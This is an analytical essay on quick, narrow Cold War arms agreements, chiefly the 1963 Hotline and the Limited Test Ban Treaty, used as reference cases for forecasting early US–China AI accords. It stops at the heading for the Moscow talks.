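# Quick, narrow US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements, 1963 to 2002, and what they suggest about early US–China AI accords

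## Quick agreements and how forecasters use them

Between 1963 and 2002 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the United States and Russia, reached several security agreements in weeks or months, while their large treaties on nuclear weapons took years. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet delegations negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They first met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the finished text on 25 July, according to their *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (The American Presidency Project, 1963). The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), on long-range missiles and the defences against them, took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START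 I) took longer. Negotiators began work in 1982, and the Soviet side broke off the talks before returning to them in 1985, according to Sokov's *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (2025). The two presidents signed the treaty in 1991.

The test ban belongs to a group of five small agreements:

| Agreement | Year | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | 1963 | Set up a direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies |
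| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Laid down rules for warships and military aircraft meeting on or above the high seas |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 1991 | Pledged each side, by separate announcements, to withdraw many shorter-range nuclear weapons |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Committed each side to cut its strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012 |

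"US–Soviet or US–Russian agreements" is a loose label for the five. Britain was also an original party to the test ban, which under Article III could not take effect until Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all ratified it. In the 1991 initiatives, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced steps for his own forces, expecting the other to match them. Diplomats call such steps reciprocal unilateral measures. The two presidents signed no common text, and the initiatives were not an agreement in the legal sense.

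The speed of these five agreements matters because the United States and China, which in September 2026 announced a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, may negotiate further AI accords. Anyone estimating how long that would take has few precedents. It is unclear whether these five, though obvious candidates, are the right ones to use.

### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster who reasons from precedent takes what psychologists call the outside view. Collins, in *The outside view*, defines this as an estimate based on a class of similar previous cases. The reference class is that set of past cases, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across it. The inside view instead starts from the particulars of the current case, including the plan, the people and the progress so far.

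The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, learned it while working on a school textbook. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes his team in Israel in the 1970s, which had met every Friday for about a year and drafted a couple of chapters. Each member privately estimated how long a complete draft would take. The estimates centred on two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed between seven and ten years. He had already known this when he gave an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

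Fox's answer included both a failure rate and a range of durations. In diplomacy, the failure rate is easier to overlook, because a list of signed agreements shows how long successful talks lasted but omits the talks that collapsed. A forecaster who works from such a list will overestimate the chance of success, and probably the speed as well.

A base rate is also only a starting point, which Kahneman says should be adjusted for facts about the particular case. Fox ranked the textbook team slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the record of the other teams. Kahneman concedes that the close match between that record and the eight years the book eventually took was a fluke. He argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided that the reference class is "properly chosen".

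People have used the method despite that proviso. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) describes it as a technique of superior forecasters. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended in 2005 that planners use it alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects.

No formula determines the right reference class. Conceptually's *Reference class forecasting* calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". For example, one person might compare a manuscript to books in general, which usually take a year to write, while another compares it to cookbooks, which take more than five years. With plenty of records, forecasters can at least check whether cookbooks really differ from other books, and adding or dropping one title hardly changes the average. With five agreements, each one supplies a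 fifth of the evidence, so adding or dropping one can change the average much more.

Suppose that in 1973 a forecaster had only the Moscow test ban talks and SALT I to use in predicting how long the next US–Soviet agreement would take. The forecast would be ten days if the new talks resembled the test ban talks, or thirty months if they resembled SALT I. Averaging the two gives about fifteen months, which is close to neither. The arithmetic is trivial, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the earlier judgement about what the new talks are like.

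Another weakness of small reference classes is that their members may share a cause. The Hotline memorandum and the test ban text came five weeks apart, under the same two leaders and after the same crisis. A forecaster can therefore learn less from them than from two agreements reached in unrelated circumstances.

### Forms of agreement

A narrow agreement deals with one practical matter, such as a communication link or a rule of conduct, and leaves the main rivalry unregulated. On the day the Hotline agreement was signed, President John F. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament", which also describes most of these agreements. The Moscow Treaty fits this definition least well because strategic warheads were at the centre of the nuclear rivalry, but it was still limited in that it imposed very few duties.

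A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret correctly without limiting the rival's forces. The Hotline is a standard example. Miller (2020) explains in *Nuclear Hotlines* that by setting it up, each government showed the other that it took the need for emergency communication seriously. The test ban was also narrow, but it was more than a confidence-building measure because it restricted what the parties could do with their weapons.

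Restrictions raise the problem of verification, or how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. This can require foreign inspectors on a country's soil, or it can be done remotely. SALT I relied on remote checks using "national technical means", which are a country's own satellites and other instruments. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or use deliberate concealment against them.

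The legal form of an agreement also affects how quickly it takes effect. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent to it. An executive agreement is one the president concludes without that vote, and it can bind the country internationally just as a treaty does. An agreement binds its parties from the date it enters into force, and the negotiators decide whether that is the day of signature or must wait for further steps.

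In 1963 Washington and Moscow concluded one agreement that took effect on signature and another that required ratification. The Hotline *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) entered into force on 20 June, the day the two sides signed it, leaving no time for a Senate vote. Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* dates the test ban's signature to 5 August, the Senate's action to 24 September and entry into force to 10 October. Between signature and the vote, the treaty went through extensive hearings and almost three weeks of floor debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed* gives the vote as 80 to 19, which was 14 more than the two-thirds required. A less popular treaty could have stalled in the Senate, however quickly the diplomats had negotiated it.

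### Four clocks

How long an agreement took depends on the dates an analyst picks. Even for the Moscow talks, JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 12 days of negotiation, while the communiqué's dates imply ten. The longer count probably starts with the arrival of the Western delegations on 14 July and includes the final day.

A difference of two days matters little, but the choice of starting point can also add years. The same three powers had opened a conference on ending nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests*, 1970), and Atomic Archive credits "long years of discussion" with narrowing the disagreements before anyone travelled to Moscow. Whether those years count as part of the negotiation depends on the definition, so it helps to name four intervals and measure each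 separately.

The proposal clock runs from the first formal proposal of a measure to agreement, and the negotiation clock runs from the opening of the talks that produced the text to agreement. The force clock runs from agreement to entry into force, and the operation clock runs from agreement until the measure works in practice. "Agreement" means the point at which the sides have settled the text, which may be some days before they sign it. Reciprocal unilateral measures have no common text, so the nearest equivalent is the second government's matching announcement.

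The four clocks can give different durations for the same agreement. A government may propose an idea years before its rival will discuss it, and the talks may then take only a week. An agreement to install equipment can be legally binding before the equipment is installed. A forecaster who treats one agreement's negotiation clock and another's proposal clock as the same measure of "how long it took" will get a meaningless base rate.

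### The missile crisis and the Geneva committee

Both agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of the island, and American forces went to DEFCON 2, an alert level that signalled imminent war. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the Office of the Historian, reports that by 27 October, when Soviet fire brought down an American U-2, Kennedy and his advisers were preparing to attack within days. Messages between the leaders travelled too slowly to keep up. On 26 October the American embassy in Moscow received a letter in which the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a way out. The times on the State Department's copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), show that it was sent to the White House about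 eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy. A second message with stiffer terms followed the next day, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Soviet intentions. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, Kennedy replied to the radio broadcast of the message because the official text had still not arrived. In that reply, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he wrote of events that "could have become unmanageable" and asked for priority for a test ban. Khrushchev also wanted to continue discussing nuclear weapons and disarmament, as he wrote in the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that failure in Cuba had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was exhausted as a policy. Sokov argues more generally that the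 time right after a serious crisis may be particularly favourable for arms control. If so, forecasts that assume the speed of 1963 in calmer years will probably be too optimistic.

The United States and the Soviet Union already had a place to talk as permanent co-chairmen of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962. France stayed away, so only seventeen delegations attended. *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (Zorin and Dean, 1962), the committee's first progress report to the United Nations, gives its primary objective as general and complete disarmament. Under the Soviet draft treaty, every state would have disbanded its armed forces within four years and kept only a lightly armed police force.

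More modest ideas had a subordinate place in the programme. A committee of the whole was to consider, among other things, measures for "the consolidation of confidence among States", and by June it had held eight meetings on war propaganda. A subcommittee of the three nuclear powers took over the test ban talks from the 1958 conference and met 18 times in the same period without reaching a treaty. The agreements reached in the summer of 1963 were negotiated by only two or three countries. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the acting American and Soviet representatives to the committee, signed the Hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and less than four weeks later the three nuclear powers took up the test ban in Moscow.

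## Agreeing to a communication link: the 1963 Hotline

The memorandum that Stelle and Tsarapkin signed in Geneva in June 1963 committed each government to install telegraph equipment, keep it running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. It limited no weapons and required less of the governments than any of the other four agreements, which makes the Hotline the clearest example of a narrow agreement in the group. Even so, the idea was about five years old by then, and both governments had formally proposed versions of it before the missile crisis.

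### From a private suggestion to a signed text

The idea of a hotline grew out of a wider worry about surprise attack. The Soviet Union was the first country to propose specific safeguards against it, in 1954, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Experts from both sides discussed the problem in Geneva in 1958 without reaching a result. That year Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between adversaries, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested to American officials that the two leaders have a direct link (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

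Schelling was thinking about war as well as crises. In a 1957 essay that Miller quotes, Schelling argued that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the limits, and that fighting makes such limits very hard to negotiate. He later added that a general war would probably begin by accident or with great reluctance, and that stopping it would require some means of communication, which had to be provided in advance.

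In 1960, Gorkin took the idea to Khrushchev and to Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later advised Kennedy to propose a direct telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not raise it. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* reports that a presidential task force also recommended a link that year, but neither the military nor the State Department approved. Since Rusk headed the State Department, his officials were presumably divided.

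In 1962 both governments attached the idea of a communication link to their plans for general and complete disarmament. The American draft of 18 April called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March had no such provision, but the Soviet side added improved communications by amendment on 16 July. It would not separate the amendment from the rest of its programme, so in practice the link had to wait for general and complete disarmament. Kennedy was in no hurry either. When a reporter asked him on 23 July about a direct telephone line to Khrushchev, he replied that the problem was a difference of viewpoint, not communications.

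The missile crisis changed this. Foster (1962) reported to Kennedy, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Foster)*, that senior American officials met on 10 November, less than two weeks after the crisis ended, to settle their position for the next session in Geneva. The resulting working paper of 12 December proposed several measures against accidental war, including a communications link. The Soviet side could accept the measures together or one at a time, so the link no longer depended on the disarmament programme. The paper said in general terms that the link was for emergencies, and added that other uses would do no harm. Because it didn't list the situations in which leaders might use the link, the diplomats had one less definition to argue about.

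On 5 April 1963 the Soviet side agreed to a link. According to Miller, this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The remaining talks dealt with equipment, routes and money. The agreement signed on 20 June settled those and made the promises binding. On 30 August the American operators sent a first test message, a sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog that used every letter and number on the machine. The reply came in Russian and showed that the Soviet keys worked too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

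The proposal clock is therefore fourteen months counted from the American draft of April 1962, or just over six counted from the December working paper. April is the better starting point for a forecaster, because the measure had already been proposed then and made no progress. The negotiation clock is at most eleven weeks, counted from the Soviet acceptance. The force clock is zero and the operation clock is ten weeks.

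### How slow the messages were in October 1962

Accounts of the Hotline usually begin with the delays of the missile crisis, but the figures vary. The most precise is eleven and a half hours for Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, based on the times in the embassy's telegram. A messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington), and the White House had the text at 9:15 p.m. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, rounds the interval to about twelve hours and includes the time needed to decode, translate and interpret the letter. *Time*, reporting the Soviet acceptance in 1963, put the slowest exchanges at seven hours. The telegram with Khrushchev's letter was secret, so the magazine's reporters probably did not know about the longest delay.

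The same telegram shows roughly where the time went. The embassy dated it 7 p.m., a little over two hours after the messenger arrived, and staff must have spent much of that time translating. The other nine hours passed between 7 p.m. and delivery to the White House. A direct teletype link would have removed most of those nine hours, but someone would still have had to translate the letter.

Deliberation accounted for more of the delay than transmission did. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962) went out at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, more than thirty-four hours after Khrushchev's letter had reached the embassy. Delivery took about a third of that time. For the rest, Kennedy and his advisers had the letter and were deciding how to respond, with the second, harsher Soviet message also in front of them from the morning of the 27th.

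The Americans found a faster way than cable to deliver their own messages. They handed the reply of 27 October to the Soviet embassy in Washington and gave it to the press. At 4:35 p.m. the next day, the White House released Kennedy's answer to Khrushchev's broadcast, and the telegram to Moscow followed at 5:03. Publication was quick, but it meant both leaders were bargaining in public. A private link was meant to let them communicate quickly without publishing their messages.

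### What the two governments promised to install

The body of the *Memorandum of Understanding* is three short paragraphs, and the detail is in an annex. The main circuit was a telegraph line from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and took over if the line failed. Both circuits could send and receive at the same time.

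Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington sent them in English. The receiving side translated them and could take some care over it, but each capital needed printers for the other's language. The Soviet Union supplied four sets of Russian-language equipment to Washington, and the United States supplied four English-language sets to Moscow. Each delivery included a year's spare parts, and neither side paid for the exchange.

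Encryption required a different arrangement. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding machines at cost. Each government prepared the keying tapes that set the cipher for its outgoing messages, and gave them to the other side's embassy in its own capital. American diplomats in Moscow, for example, collected the tapes Washington would use to decode Soviet messages.

The Soviet Union paid to rent the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid to rent it from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section between Helsinki and London equally. Each paid for its own transmissions on the radio circuit. The annex let the agencies that ran the link agree on other technical changes between themselves, so they could adopt a new operating procedure without new diplomatic negotiations.

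Rusk had proposed a telephone in 1961, but the hotline was planned as a teletype link instead, and the red telephone of popular memory never existed. Kennedy thought a few heated words on a telephone might lead to war, according to *Time*. Simon and Simon add the risks of a mistranslation or an awkward phrase, and describe teletype as a cooler medium that gave leaders time to think. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the Soviet one was in the Kremlin.

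The memorandum does not oblige leaders to send or answer messages. It also has no inspection clause and did not need one, because compliance was easier to check than it is under most agreements on military forces. Operators tested the link every day, so each side would have noticed almost at once if the other had stopped maintaining its end.

The memorandum's modest contents also explain why it took effect on signature. Kennedy could conclude it as an executive agreement because it concerned equipment that his departments could buy, lease and run. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 required a treaty or further legislation before a president could commit the country to reducing or limiting its armed forces, but an agreement to set up a telegraph line made no such commitment.

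### June 1967

The Arms Control Association records an American message on the link after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. Washington backed Israel and Moscow backed the Arab states. Simon and Simon count nineteen messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, from 5 to 10 June, plus one telegram from Rusk that the Americans sent again over the link. No message was longer than 500 words.

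Neither side used the link during the three weeks before the 1967 war, while Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel. Kosygin's first message came six hours after the fighting began and proposed nothing specific. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it beforehand, since it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They concede that Moscow may not have known that Syria and Jordan were fighting.

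On 6 June messages on the link moved faster than instructions to the diplomats who had to act on them. Kosygin's message setting out Soviet terms for a ceasefire reached Johnson at dawn, and Johnson replied about five hours later. By then the American and Soviet ambassadors at the United Nations were already meeting, and the American gave his counterpart the substance of Johnson's reply in person. The Soviet ambassador still needed new instructions, so to save time a deputy foreign minister in Moscow telephoned New York on an open line to say that they were coming. The two ambassadors then agreed on a ceasefire text. Forty-five minutes later Kosygin told Johnson over the link, but Johnson already knew.

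Johnson's complaint of the same day had more effect. Soviet media had accused American aircraft of joining the attack on Egypt, and American diplomats had protested with little success. Johnson told Kosygin to check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government questioned its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson this, and American diplomats kept rebutting a charge Moscow had already dropped.

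The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Kosygin first heard of the incident from Johnson over the link. The Americans also explained the movements of their fleet, which Soviet commanders might have taken for preparations to enter the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This is very close to the situation envisaged in the 1962 working paper, in which one side makes a sudden military movement and its innocent explanation reaches the other in time.

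Two days later Kosygin used the same link to issue an ultimatum. With Israeli troops advancing in Syria, he warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe" and said that the Soviet Union would take necessary steps, including military ones, unless Israel stopped. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no threat in his messages. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus. The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and Kosygin agreed to contact Syria, where the United States had no working embassy.

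Miller concludes that the link made the crisis worse at one critical moment. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to calm American reactions, and they point to a drawback of speed. While the messages were passing, a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention. The leaders had dealt with the matter by the time the two met, so the lunch could not have helped if the exchange had gone badly.

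It is hard to say how the week would have gone without the link. Kosygin could have sent the same ultimatum through the embassy, but Johnson's reassurance would also have taken longer to arrive, and the ultimatum demanded action within hours. The quick exchange probably helped on 10 June, but only because Johnson's reply was calmer than Kosygin's message.

### Later upgrades

Washington and Moscow modernised the link three times during the Cold War. A working group drawn from the SALT delegations negotiated the first upgrade agreement, signed on 30 September 1971. It added two satellite circuits, one on the Western Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Molniya system, and kept the telegraph line in reserve. The circuits did not enter service until January 1978, more than six years after the agreement was signed.

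President Ronald Reagan proposed the second upgrade to the hotline in May 1983, after a study that Congress had ordered. According to the official summary attached to the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984), talks opened in Moscow that August, and after four rounds the two sides agreed on 17 July 1984 to add facsimile machines, which could send maps and charts. The equipment was working by 1986. An exchange of notes in June 1988 updated the arrangement again.

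Technical simplicity does not guarantee speed. Adding a fax machine to the existing link took eleven months of negotiation, while the original 1963 agreement took eleven weeks at most. Three of the four rounds of the later talks took place in 1984, when the Soviet side was refusing to continue the START negotiations, so talks on a small technical subject could go forward while the main arms talks were suspended.

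### Did the link reduce the risk of war?

In their 1964 party platform, Republicans attacked the Hotline, accusing the administration of seeking accommodations with Communism without adequate safeguards and of alienating allies by opening a hot line "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". The complaint about safeguards is weak, because the United States had given up nothing that needed protecting. The complaint about allies was stronger. Britain had tried to join the arrangement as a third partner, according to Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), and France and Britain each set up their own line to Moscow within four years. Still, a government most needs an emergency link to the country it is most likely to fight by mistake.

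A more serious criticism is that a link helps only if leaders choose to use it, and use it well. Leaders did not use it before the 1967 war, and some later messages also support the criticism. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message for the link "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller also quotes a Chatham House study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, which found that hotlines work only when each side trusts the other to want a way out.

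Defenders of the hotline can answer by pointing to its later use. Eszter Simon, in *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?*, counts about eighteen uses in the Cold War, including one in 1984, when Moscow warned Washington that a Soviet missile had strayed over the Barents Sea toward Hamburg. Such a message needs no goodwill beyond a shared wish not to be misread, and it is the strongest kind of evidence for the link. But Simon goes too far in describing every use as conciliatory, a claim that her own earlier work on Kosygin's ultimatum contradicts.

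*Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) reports that by the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast as the link or faster, yet leaders went on using it. The paper proposes that a message on the link works as a signal. When both leaders see a crisis and the exchange stays private between them, using the link invites each to behave for the moment as if he trusted the other. Johnson's complaint about the carriers fits this idea, since the same complaint had achieved little through normal channels. But the paper relies on two crises, in 1967 and 1973, and the superpowers managed both successfully. Without a case in which leaders used the link but failed to contain the crisis, one cannot tell whether the signal helped or whether the leaders already wanted a settlement and happened to use the link.

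A larger sample would be hard to assemble. Simon and Simon's 2017 article refers to eleven known Cold War episodes, while the later count is about eighteen uses. Neither government has published an official list, so nobody can calculate how often the link helped.

The case for Schelling's hope that the Hotline would help to limit or end a nuclear war is weaker still. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the link might not survive any but the most limited nuclear exchange, and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Ball still wanted a better link because the cost was so small. Low cost is probably the best argument for the Hotline too. It required little more than leased circuits and a staff of operators, so even a slight reduction in the chance of a misunderstanding between nuclear powers would justify the expense.

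Washington and Moscow have kept the hotline running since 1963, now as a secure email connection, and early in the Ukraine war in 2022 they agreed on another line for de-escalation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022). This suggests that both governments find such links useful, though not necessarily for emergencies. The Clingendael paper argues that since 1962 governments have come to value hotlines more for prestige than for use in a crisis.

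## Leaving out the disputed part: the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

Unlike the Hotline, the test ban began as a large project. American, British and Soviet diplomats spent almost five years trying to ban nuclear tests of every kind. They could not agree on how to police a ban on underground tests, so they left those tests out and reached agreement in July 1963.

The dispute was over underground tests, which were hard to verify from abroad. A bomb that explodes in the open air produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and radioactive debris that winds carry across borders, so other countries can detect it with instruments on their own territory. Rock traps most of the debris from an underground explosion, and in the 1950s seismologists often could not tell the explosion's seismic wave from that of a small earthquake. Alexander Akalovsky, an American official at the talks, said in an interview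 for ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, that Washington wanted any country that saw a suspicious "wiggle" on its seismograph to have the right to send a team to the spot. Khrushchev regarded such teams as spies, but a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea did not need them.

### Trying for a full ban

Fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions, made nuclear testing a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the forecast, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers that the world took Americans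 for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but his officials disagreed about whether to stop testing.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced a halt to its own tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. Eisenhower still found it encouraging enough to offer a one-year suspension of tests the day after the scientists finished. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through their last tests, then began a moratorium and the Geneva conference on a permanent ban.

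Data from American underground tests that autumn cast doubt on the scientific basis for the talks. They suggested that small earthquakes were far more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva scientists had assumed, and harder to tell from explosions. When the Americans presented this in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions. The Soviet scientists who disputed the earthquake figures were right. According to Burr and Montford, US Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years.

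A second problem was deliberate concealment. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. In theory this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like half a kiloton. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher found the theory sound but doubted it was practical, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. Eisenhower's science adviser then told him that to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests, inspectors would have to visit every Soviet tremor equivalent to half a kiloton. On the inflated estimate, there were about 1,715 of these a year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

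Western officials therefore had reason to propose a partial ban well before 1963. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, suggested one in January 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that the Soviet side could then walk out and leave Washington with the blame. Eisenhower made the offer anyway on 13 April, proposing to ban atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 kilometres and widen the ban later. Khrushchev rejected the offer and held out for a full ban.

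The negotiators came closest to a broader agreement in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that everyone also suspend the smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them, and Eisenhower agreed to suspend them for one year. The length of the suspension and the number of inspections still had to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

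The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban with no international inspection, and Khrushchev rejected it within a week. In November the Soviet government offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The offer was very close to the eventual treaty, but it also required an indefinite halt to underground tests, with no means of checking it. Washington and London refused. By then both sides were willing to ban the tests they could detect from a distance, but they disagreed over whether to allow underground tests in the meantime or to suspend them on trust.

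Both superpowers resumed testing on a large scale. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the four nuclear powers of the time conducted a record 178 tests in 1962. That summer James Goodby and Thomas Pickering, two American officials who no longer expected a full ban, drafted a limited treaty and worked through five versions of it with the British. On 27 August the Western delegations in Geneva offered the Soviet side a choice between this treaty and a draft of a full ban, but the Soviet delegates rejected both.

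### How many inspections a year

The dispute over the number of inspections grew out of a compromise. The Soviet Union first wanted a veto over each inspection, which the United States would not accept. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested an annual quota, so that nobody would have to vote on individual inspections. He named no figure, and the figures the two sides later proposed were far apart.

| When | US and British offer | Soviet offer |
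|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from late in the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No figure put forward | None |

The American figure of 20 came from a sampling rule, under which inspectors would visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the agreed magnitude. The figure fell as the science improved. By 1962, research under a programme called Vela had found fewer earthquakes on Soviet territory that could be mistaken for explosions, and better ways to tell the two apart. The Soviet government argued that the same findings made inspection unnecessary.

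A misunderstanding made the last round of bargaining worse. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections, because an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said Washington would settle for two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev apparently believed he was meeting an American offer, but the Americans were still asking for eight to ten.

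Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to go down to five inspections a year. That left a gap of only two, but the two sides had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. Goodby recalled that the Americans wanted to settle what inspectors could do before discussing how many visits they needed, and that the Soviets refused. He also doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three inspections.

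Both governments had reasons beyond seismology for their positions on inspection. Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better seismographs could reduce the number of inspections Washington needed to be confident in a ban, but they could not make Moscow more willing to accept them. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

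### From Kennedy's speech to Khrushchev's offer

That spring, the three leaders agreed in private letters to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington that called for a relaxation of the Cold War. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. One practical reason for the promise, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), was that American officials expected a new Soviet test series soon and could not have had their own ready until the summer of 1964. The pledge therefore barely constrained the United States for the next year, but Khrushchev still praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt.

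Kennedy was still asking for a full ban. Three days after the speech, officials preparing for Moscow listed a partial ban as one of four possible subjects, and they spent more time on a pact against the spread of nuclear weapons. Averell Harriman, the veteran diplomat Kennedy had chosen to lead the mission, was not optimistic.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He blamed the West for the failure to agree on a broader ban, and he no longer asked for a halt to underground tests in the meantime. In the same speech he called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but he did not make clear whether the test ban depended on it.

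Khrushchev was offering almost exactly what his delegates had refused ten months earlier. The narrower scope had been available all that time, so it cannot explain the agreement by itself. The missile crisis and the breakdown of relations between Moscow and Beijing had both happened in between. According to the Office of the Historian, Harriman reported from Moscow a theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign to isolate China. The Soviet foreign minister's wife supported this theory when she told the American ambassador at a reception that Moscow needed the treaty to call the Chinese "to account" when they tested their first bomb. Washington also hoped that a ban would put pressure on China. Harriman had instructions to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

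### The Moscow talks

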